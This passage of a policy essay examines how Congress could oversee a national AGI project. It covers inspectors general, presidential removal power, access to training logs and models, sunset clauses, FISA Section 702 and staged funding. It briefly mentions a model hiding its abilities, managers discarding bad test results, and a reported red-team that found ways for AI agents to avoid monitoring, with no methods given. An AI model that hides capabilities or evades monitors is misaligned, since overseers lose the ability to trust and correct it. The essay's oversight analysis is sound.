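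Storch and several others sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had broken the law but refused to reinstate them, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025). She found that losing 30 days in office was not irreparable harm, because Trump could have given notice, waited and dismissed them anyway. The case was still open in August 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*.

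If Congress repeated the existing notice rule in an AGI law, a president could break it with few consequences. Congress could strengthen the rule by barring spending on new training runs whenever the president dismissed the project's inspector general without 30 days' notice. The project's managers would then have a reason to want the president to comply, and enforcing the rule would not require a court to reinstate the inspector general.

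Congress probably can no longer forbid the president to dismiss an inspector general except for serious misconduct. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not restrict the president's power to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court treated enforcing the law against private parties as executive power, which the president must control.

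The case did not concern inspectors general. A lawyer could argue that inspectors general mainly study and report, but they also subpoena private companies, which looks more like enforcement. America First Legal, a conservative group, had already argued in Storch's case that the few exceptions to the president's removal power do not cover inspectors general.

*Slaughter* also left open how far Congress can protect "inferior officers", who work under a more senior official. In June 2026 the full Federal Circuit, an appeals court, agreed to hear a case about whether the attorney general can dismiss such officers without restriction (Bloomberg Government's *Immigration Judges Get Full Federal Circuit Review of DOJ Firing* (2026)). If the courts allow such protection, Congress could limit the dismissal of a project inspector general appointed by a department head. But that inspector general would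 owe the job to the official whose project they were inspecting.

The Court left Congress other tools, including Senate confirmation, minimum attendance rules and supermajority votes, according to the Congressional Research Service. Hastings-Woodhouse's board could therefore keep its supermajority rule, but the president could probably remove its members at will.

A president can also weaken the system by leaving posts empty. *Inspectors General Vacancies*, a list on the inspectors general's shared website, shows that the posts at Energy, the CIA and the intelligence community were vacant in August 2025. Storch's post at the Pentagon was empty too, so none of the four offices compared above had a confirmed leader. The Senate confirmed Platte Moring for the Pentagon post that December, according to *OIG Nominees Confirmed in 2025* on for250more, a blog that follows the appointments. At the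 end of 2025, 55 percent of the 38 posts the president fills were vacant, according to the advocacy group CREW's *By leaving over 55% of presidentially appointed IG posts vacant*. Some of those vacancies began under President Biden or earlier.

An inspector general's office can keep working under an acting head, but an acting head who hopes for the permanent job has a reason to avoid angering the president. Since 2022 the law has generally limited temporary replacements to people who already work for an inspector general. For the inspectors general of the CIA and the intelligence community, this rule applies when the officeholder dies, resigns or is "otherwise unable" to serve. An AGI law should state explicitly that the rule also applies after a dismissal. It could also suspend new training runs if the president nominated nobody within a few months.

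Funding is an inspector general's other weak point. In October 2025 the president's budget office withheld funds from the council that trains and coordinates inspectors general, and released only part of them after senators from both parties objected. The president's budget must show how much each inspector general requested, so Congress can at least see a proposed cut. The bank rescue law offers a better safeguard, because it gave Barofsky's office $50 million from the rescue's own funds, with no expiry date. Congress could likewise reserve a small share of an AGI project's money for its inspector general.

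### What would an inspector need to see?

To check whether the project's managers were telling the truth about a model, an inspector general would need five kinds of access beyond the usual invoices and emails:

- *Training logs*, along with the data, code and change history that Forethought wants auditors to see. A log might show that engineers had trained a model on its own safety test.
- *Evaluation results*, with the raw answers as well as the scores. The inspector should see tests that managers discarded, since those may contain the bad news.
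- *The model itself*, including earlier saved versions and versions without the final safety training, so that experts can run their own tests without revealing the questions in advance.
- *Computing records* that show what every group of chips was doing.
- *Contractor staff*, whom inspectors can interview without a manager present.

The computing records would help an inspector find an unreported training run. A cluster of 100,000 chips provides 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. If the project's declared work accounts for 170 million, the inspector can ask about the other 46 million. Repairs, idle time and small experiments might explain most of them, but the rest might have been used to train an undisclosed model.

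Under existing law, an inspector general has a good claim to the logs and results as agency records. A model might count as "other materials", but access to its file doesn't clearly include the right to run the model for weeks on the project's computers. Congress should grant that right explicitly and require the project to provide enough computing power for the tests. It should also require the project to keep its logs and saved models, because an inspector cannot test a deleted version.

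AI companies' recent agreements with outside evaluators provide a benchmark for an inspector general's access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes agreements with METR and three other organizations, each with an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

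In one respect, METR's staff at Anthropic have more freedom than the Pentagon's inspector general, since nobody can cite national security to stop them from finishing an inquiry. But the companies chose to grant this access and could withdraw it. A national AGI project might also end it by accident, because if the government moved the companies' research into a special access program, evaluators without access to the program would have to leave. Unless the law let inspectors or cleared evaluators replace them, outsiders could learn less about the most powerful models than they did before the government took over.

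### One complaint, from start to finish

Suppose the Pentagon runs the project as a special access program. An engineer at a contractor believes that managers threw away a test result showing that a model had hidden some of its abilities. The engineer decides to tell the Pentagon's inspector general.

| Step | How it could stop | What Congress would hear |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer complains | The engineer cannot find anyone with the right clearance to tell, or fears losing the job | Nothing |
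| The office opens an inquiry | The inspector general's post is vacant and the acting head is cautious | Nothing |
| Investigators ask to join the access list | Project officials keep delaying | Possibly a mention in the next semiannual report |
| The secretary of defense learns of the inquiry | The secretary forbids it | A notice within 30 days and reasons up to 30 days later |
| The office subpoenas the contractor's logs | The company refuses and the Justice Department does not go to court | Nothing automatic |
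| Experts test the model | Their clearances take months, or the project has deleted the version in question | Nothing automatic |
| The office writes its findings | The president dismisses the inspector general | 30 days' notice, if the president obeys the law |
| The secretary forwards the findings | Officials restrict the classified text to a few senior members | A report that most members cannot read |

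Congress is guaranteed to hear quickly if the secretary formally blocks an investigation or the inspector general is lawfully dismissed, but usually not if officials only delay. An official who wanted to bury the complaint would therefore do better to stall the investigators, for example by losing their paperwork, than to ask the secretary for an order. The inspector general's semiannual report must describe any significant delay in giving the office information, but it could arrive long after the project had replaced the model.

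Congress could close this gap with a deadline. If the project did not grant a request for access within ten days, for example, the inspector general would have to treat the request as refused and tell the committees directly. The law could also require the project to preserve every relevant log and model as soon as the inspector general opened an inquiry.

### Leaks, delay and scarce experts

Every additional person with access to a secret project could reveal it. An inspector is a particular risk because the job involves looking across the compartments that keep most engineers from seeing one another's work, so a foreign intelligence service might learn more by recruiting an inspector than by recruiting an engineer.

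A team of 20 inspectors would add little to the risk of leaks from a project with thousands of staff. Klaus Fuchs was a physicist on the Manhattan Project when he gave its secrets to the Soviet Union. Inspectors could also work in the project's buildings and on its computers, so that no copy of the model left. The risk of leaks justifies keeping the team small and its rules strict, but it does not justify letting the secretary keep the whole team out.

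Inspections would slow the project somewhat. Auditors can read logs without interrupting a training run, but engineers would have to answer questions, and tests would use computing power that researchers wanted. Managers might also put less in writing if they expected an investigator to read it. Congress could reserve a fixed share of the project's computing power for inspectors, perhaps 1 percent, so that they would not have to negotiate for each test.

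The lack of qualified people may be the hardest problem to solve. Inspectors general and their staff issued 2,042 audit, inspection and evaluation reports in fiscal 2024, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, and their investigations led to 3,675 criminal prosecutions. Few of these people have trained or tested a frontier AI model. An inspector general can hire outside experts, but federal law caps their daily pay far below what leading AI companies offer. The office can also contract with a firm if Congress provides the money.

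A few skilled people can still find a lot. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes a three-week test of the system OpenAI used to monitor its AI agents, carried out by two researchers, one of them from Redwood Research. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to those runs for its most capable models.

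An inspector general could begin with perhaps a dozen specialists if Congress let the office pay them well and the government gave them security clearances before the first training run. Many would come from the project's contractors or hope to work for them later. The law could bar specialists from inspecting a recent employer and make them wait before joining a contractor, though a long wait would shrink an already small pool of candidates.

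## Would an expiry date or a vote to end the project work?

An inspector general can tell Congress that a project has become dangerous but cannot end it. Congress could give itself ways to end the project in the original law by setting an expiry date, guaranteeing itself a vote, or releasing the money in stages. An expiry date is the strongest of these tools against a president who wants to continue, but it is also the most likely to close a useful project by accident.

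### Why a vote to stop needs the president

Until 1983, Congress could cancel many executive decisions by legislative veto, without the president's signature. In 1974 an immigration judge allowed Jagdish Chadha, a student from Kenya who had overstayed his visa, to remain in the country. The House overruled the decision the next year. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the House could not do this alone. The Court reasoned that a vote changing someone's legal rights is legislation, so both chambers must pass it and the president must have a chance to veto it. Justice Byron White, who dissented, counted nearly 200 laws with similar provisions.

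A clause that let Congress close an AGI project by its own resolution would fail for the same reason. Congress would need a joint resolution, which becomes law the same way a bill does, and a president who wanted the project could veto the resolution. With a sunset clause, the project's supporters would have to pass a law to continue it, and in the Senate they would usually need 60 votes to end debate.

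Suppose the president wants to continue, every member votes, and the House divides in the same proportions as the Senate.

| Senators who want to continue | Vote to terminate | Sunset | Sunset with a guaranteed renewal vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Project ends, over a veto | Project ends | Project ends |
| 40 | Project continues after a veto | Project ends | Project ends |
| 57 | Project continues | Project ends if opponents block the bill | Project continues |
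| 65 | Project continues | Project continues | Project continues |

If the project continues until Congress votes to end it, it survives with only 40 percent support. An ordinary expiry date can close the project even when 57 percent of members want to keep it. Congress could avoid both results by writing a procedure into the law that guarantees a renewal vote and limits debate, so that a simple majority decides.

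Congress used such a procedure for its 2003 ban on imports from Burma, which expired every year unless a new joint resolution renewed it. Congress renewed the ban each year through 2012 and let it lapse in 2013, after political reforms in Burma. Although this expiry was cleaner than most, President Obama then kept the ban on Burmese jade and rubies by executive order.

### Votes to end national emergencies

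Congress has tested termination votes most often under the National Emergencies Act of 1976. The Act originally let Congress end an emergency without the president's signature. After *Chadha*, Congress changed the law to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. The Act requires each chamber to consider a vote on ending each emergency every six months, but neither chamber held one until 2019.

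That year both chambers voted to end the emergency President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. The Senate vote was 59–41, with twelve Republicans joining the Democrats. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell well short of the two-thirds it needed to override him. A second attempt that autumn failed in the same way. The clearest success came in 2023, when President Biden signed a resolution ending the Covid-19 emergency about a month earlier than he had planned.

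In 2025 the Senate voted several times to end the emergencies behind Trump's tariffs. House leaders avoided a vote by passing a rule that stopped calendar days from counting toward the Act's deadline. The House did not vote until February 2026, after a few Republicans refused to extend the rule. It then voted 219 to 211 to end the emergency behind the Canadian tariffs. Later that month, the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law Trump had used did not authorize tariffs.

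No law can fully guarantee a vote on ending the project, because the Constitution lets each chamber write its own rules, and House leaders could use those rules to block the vote. The project would then continue. With an expiry date, it would end unless Congress voted to renew it, so leaders who support the project would want to hold the vote.

National emergencies also have an expiry date, but it does little to limit them. Each one lapses after a year unless the president publishes a notice renewing it, and presidents have renewed the 1979 emergency over Iran every year since. An AGI law should therefore not let the president alone extend the project's expiry date.

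### Four things that can expire

| What expires | What stops | What can continue | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A legal power | New uses of the power | Contracts or orders already in force | Defense Production Act, autumn 2025 |
| Funding | New commitments | Payment of existing bills | One-year appropriations |
| An organization | Its staff and authority | The same work at another agency | The Pentagon's AGI committee, due to expire in December 2027 |
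| An oversight body | Audits and hearings | The program it watched | Joint Committee on Defense Production, 1977 |

Congress could set different expiry dates for the project's organization, its funding and its authority to train models. If only the organization expired, the president could move its engineers to another agency with suitable funds. If only the funding expired, a no-year reserve or private investors could keep the computers running. To stop the project, Congress would have to end the authority to train models and bar spending on training from any account, including private money that the government controls.

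The wording of an expiry provision matters as much as its date. Many laws authorize money for a program "through" a certain year without ending the program's legal powers, and Congress can keep funding it after that year. The Congressional Budget Office counted $516 billion in fiscal 2024 appropriations for activities whose authorizations had lapsed. The largest was veterans' health care, whose authorization had lapsed in 1998. A law that authorized appropriations for an AGI project "through fiscal 2029" would therefore not end the project's legal powers after that year, though many people would read it as a sunset clause.

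Oversight should last longer than the project. The Defense Production Act created a joint committee of Congress to oversee its use, but the committee stopped operating in 1977, according to Congressional Research Service testimony (2025). The president still has the Act's powers. Congress handled other parts of the Act better by exempting a few sections from its sunset, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) explains. One of these sections protects suppliers from damages claims, so that protection does not lapse with the president's powers. An AGI law could likewise make the duties to report, preserve records and protect whistleblowers permanent.

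### A surveillance law that expired while the surveillance continued

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is the best recent test of an expiry date on a secret program. It lets the government collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American communications companies without a court order for each target. Congress passed it in 2008 with an expiry date and set a new one at each renewal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), Congress has generally used those renewals to change the law.

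A sunset gives Congress a regular chance to restrict or expand a program. In the 2024 renewal, for example, Congress required yearly training for the FBI on searching the collected messages and more oversight of its most sensitive searches. It also banned the collection of messages that merely mention a target, which the government had been free to resume since 2018 after giving Congress notice and normally waiting 30 days. But Congress also expanded the program by adding the fight against drug trafficking to its purposes and covering more kinds of companies.

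The FBI's searches for Americans' communications fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The renewal of Section 702 does not explain the whole drop, because it partly wrote into law approval procedures that the FBI already used. The approaching renewal vote may have encouraged the FBI to adopt those procedures.

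The 2024 law was due to expire on April 20, 2026. Congress moved the date to April 30 and then to June 12. On June 5, a further extension failed a procedural vote in the Senate when seven Republicans joined the Democrats (CBS News, *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears*, 2026). The following week the House also failed to pass a short extension, and members left for a recess (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026).

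Members of Congress had argued for years over whether the FBI should need a warrant to search Americans' messages, but the immediate obstacle to extending Section 702 was a dispute over an appointment. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) reported that Democrats had turned against an extension after Trump chose Bill Pulte to oversee the intelligence agencies. An AGI project with an expiry date could likewise end because of a dispute that had little to do with AI.

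Section 702 of FISA expired on June 12, but the surveillance continued. A special court had reportedly approved another year of collection in March, and the 2008 law keeps existing orders in force until they run out. That will be on March 17, 2027, about nine months after the sunset, according to Sledge (2026) in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. Companies cannot refuse to cooperate in the meantime, because the court can still enforce its orders against them, as it did after an earlier surveillance law expired in 2008 (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal*, 2026).

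That grace period prevented a sudden loss of intelligence gathering, but in an AGI law it could defeat the purpose of the expiry date. If the project could approve its own training runs a year ahead, its managers could approve one the day before the law expired and spend the next year building a much stronger model.

Shortly before the June deadline, the Republican chairs of the Senate intelligence and judiciary committees urged the administration to prepare an executive order, if necessary, authorizing surveillance to fill the gap. A president might claim similar authority to continue an AGI project. To make that harder, the law could explicitly forbid training after the expiry date, because courts give a president the least leeway when Congress has prohibited something.

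By November, the senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, wanted to restore Section 702 before January, when their party takes control of both chambers. Critics of the program would rather wait for the new members. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes an effort to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill, which members are reluctant to reject. As of mid-November, negotiators had not decided whether to include it.

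The Patriot Act, passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001, had similar expiry dates. In 2015, three surveillance powers from that act and a later law lapsed for a day before Congress renewed them with new limits, following public anger over the mass collection of phone records. They lapsed again on March 15, 2020. The House had passed a three-year extension the week before, according to EFF, a digital rights group, but the two chambers never agreed on a text. Congress does not appear to have revived the powers since.

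Even so, the government could keep using them in investigations that had begun before the date. According to a Justice Department letter, the sunset also returned parts of the surveillance law to their wording of October 25, 2001, the day before the Patriot Act became law, so the government fell back on its older powers. An AGI project would have no older law to fall back on, so the law creating it would need to say what its staff could still do after that law expired.

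### An expiry date that Congress keeps moving

The Defense Production Act has had an expiry date since 1950. Within a few years, Congress let several of the original powers expire, including control of wages and prices, the settlement of labor disputes and limits on consumer credit, which directly affected millions of people. Congress has renewed the remaining powers so many times that the date now looks like a formality. These powers mostly concern government suppliers, who get contracts and subsidies from them.

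Congress renewed the Act for five years in 2014 and six in 2018. Since the lapse in late 2025, it has managed only short extensions:

| Law | New expiry date |
|---|---|
| November 2025 spending law | January 30, 2026 |
| December 2025 defense act | September 30, 2026 |
| September 2026 stopgap | December 11, 2026 |

The Act's expiry date will probably move again. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reports that members of Congress expect another stopgap funding bill lasting until February or March. That bill could include another short extension of the Act.

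The most recent extension was one sentence in a large stopgap package. *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), the Senate Appropriations Committee's draft of that part of the package, lists it between food aid and fees for testing toxic chemicals. A member who wanted to vote against the extension because of how the president was using the Act would also have had to vote against veterans' programs and keeping the government open. About 90 percent of voting members supported the package.

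Section 702 has stayed controversial because it has organized critics in both parties and the government publishes yearly figures they can use. A secret AGI project might have neither. Its contractors and the states with its data centers would lobby for renewal, while the people who might object would know little about it. Congress could therefore come to renew it as routinely as it renews the Defense Production Act.

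### Releasing the money in stages

Congress can also appropriate money for one stage of a project and withhold the rest until the project meets a condition. The condition can be an event, such as a report from an inspector general, or a new law. It cannot be a committee's approval, which would be another legislative veto. (Congress still writes such clauses, and agencies often respect them to stay on good terms with the committees that fund them.)

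Congress used both staged funding and a complete cutoff against Total Information Awareness, a DARPA program to find terrorists by searching through enormous amounts of personal data. In February 2003, Congress ordered funding to stop after 90 days unless the Pentagon sent it a detailed report or the president certified that stopping would endanger national security. It also required a new law before anyone could use the system on Americans. The Pentagon sent its report in May and renamed the program Terrorism Information Awareness.

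The report did not satisfy Congress, which ended the program's funding that September and closed the office that ran it. But the same law allowed work on some of the tools to continue for foreign intelligence, with the details in a classified annex. In 2006 Shane Harris reported in the National Journal that two of the main projects had been renamed Basketball and Topsail and moved to a research office at the National Security Agency.

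Congress therefore stopped the public program but not all of the research. Some members had agreed to that, but most could not easily have followed what happened next. To close an AGI project completely, Congress would have to apply the ban to its models, code and successors, whatever they are called, at every agency.

Staged funding has an advantage over an expiry date, because a missed condition can pause the next training run without closing the laboratory. A stopgap funding bill would normally preserve the condition. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division A*, a summary of the current stopgap, says the money carries the same terms as the previous year's. Staged funding is weak if the president can release the money by certifying that national security requires it, because the condition then requires only a signature.

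### How often should Congress vote?

The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter doubles about every nine months. If that continued, the computing power sold each quarter would be 2^(*m*/9) times as large after *m* months.

| Time between votes | Doublings | Growth in quarterly sales |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.3 | About 2.5-fold |
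| 2 years | 2.7 | About 6-fold |
| 5 years | 6.7 | About 100-fold |

If Congress gave an AGI project a five-year term, as it gave the Defense Production Act in 2014, the project could end the term with many times the computing power it had when members approved it. That is a good reason to avoid a five-year term. But the figures on worldwide chip sales do not show that two years is safe or that one year is necessary, because the project's own computing power could grow faster or slower. A model trained with 100 times as much computing power also does not become 100 times as capable or dangerous, and researchers can make a model much better without more chips.

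Legislators can't rely on the pace of growth staying the same. Epoch AI found that growth had been roughly sixfold a year in 2023, which would mean 36-fold growth over two years. An interval chosen to suit one rate of growth could be badly wrong by the next vote.

A two-year sunset would fit the legislative calendar because each new Congress would vote once on whether to renew the project. The date should fall in the middle of an odd-numbered year, perhaps June 30, when new members have had a few months to learn about the project. A December date in an election year would make a hurried renewal more likely, like the one Himes and Warner want for Section 702. Yearly votes would fit the annual defense act, but members would have less time to study the evidence and suppliers would face more uncertainty.

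Congress could add a limit based on computing power to cover surprises between the votes. For example, the project might need a new law before any training run that used more than four times the effective compute of the largest run Congress had approved. If the project's runs grew at the rate Epoch AI estimates, it would reach that limit after 18 months, and Congress would vote sooner if they grew faster.

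### What happens to the models and data centers

The Manhattan Project's plants and laboratories went to a new agency. An AGI project's assets would be harder to transfer, and a law with an expiry date would have to settle in advance what would happen to them.

A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. They fit on a few disks, and anyone who steals a copy has the whole model. Deleting the weights when the project ends would best protect against theft, but it would also destroy evidence an inspector general might need and waste billions of dollars if Congress renewed the project a month later. Congress could instead require the project to move every copy to secure storage at a different agency and forbid anyone to run the model without a new law. The agency could then delete the copies after a year or two. The contracts must also specify whether a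 company that helped train the model may keep a copy, since that copy could still exist after the project ends.

Data centers are easier to deal with. Agencies can normally offer the rest of the government any property they no longer need, so scientists might take over the computers. But the Pentagon could also take them and continue the project's work, unless the law restricted their use. If a company owned the buildings, the government would have to pay any cancellation fee, and the law should reserve money for it.

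Many of the project's engineers would look for other jobs as the expiry date approached, much as key people left the Manhattan Project while Congress was deciding its future. Bonuses for staying until the end would help the project close safely. Engineers who left would still have a duty to keep secrets, but they would remember how to train a model, and some would take that knowledge to companies with weaker security.

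The hardest decisions would concern models already in use. If the National Security Agency relied on one to defend military networks, switching it off as soon as the authorization expired could be dangerous, so Congress would almost certainly vote for renewal. The law could instead stop all training immediately but let agencies run existing versions for another six months, for listed purposes only. It could also require each agency to show once a year that it could manage without the models it used.

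### Could an expiry date backfire?

If a public expiry date led China's leaders to expect the American project to close in 2029, they might refuse to negotiate limits on AI before then, or keep building until it closed. This would matter most in the final months before a renewal vote that looked likely to fail. But China could not count on an expiry, since Congress usually renews national security laws and could revive the project afterward. Private companies would also still be building advanced AI in the United States. A permanent project has the opposite problem, because China has less reason to slow down if it thinks the United States never will.

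A deadline might also tempt managers to start a risky training run early so they would have an impressive model to show Congress. Ordinary budgets provide some evidence for this. *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (2017), by the economists Jeffrey Liebman and Neale Mahoney, found that federal agencies spent almost five times as much on contracts in the last week of the fiscal year as in an average week. Technology projects from that week also received lower quality ratings. Congress could reduce the temptation by forbidding new large runs in the 90 days before a sunset and letting unspent training money pay for safety research afterward. The project would lose some speed, but it could still test its existing models and prepare the next run during the 90 days.

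The most likely way for an expiry date to fail is that Congress renews the project routinely. Congress could require GAO and the project's inspector general to report at least 90 days before each expiry date, with a public summary and a classified version for every member of Congress. The report would cover costs, safety tests, the latest evidence about China, and whether the reasons for starting the project still held. Congress could also require a separate vote on renewal, but a later Congress could ignore that requirement and extend the date in a single line of a spending bill, as Congress has done for the Defense Production Act.
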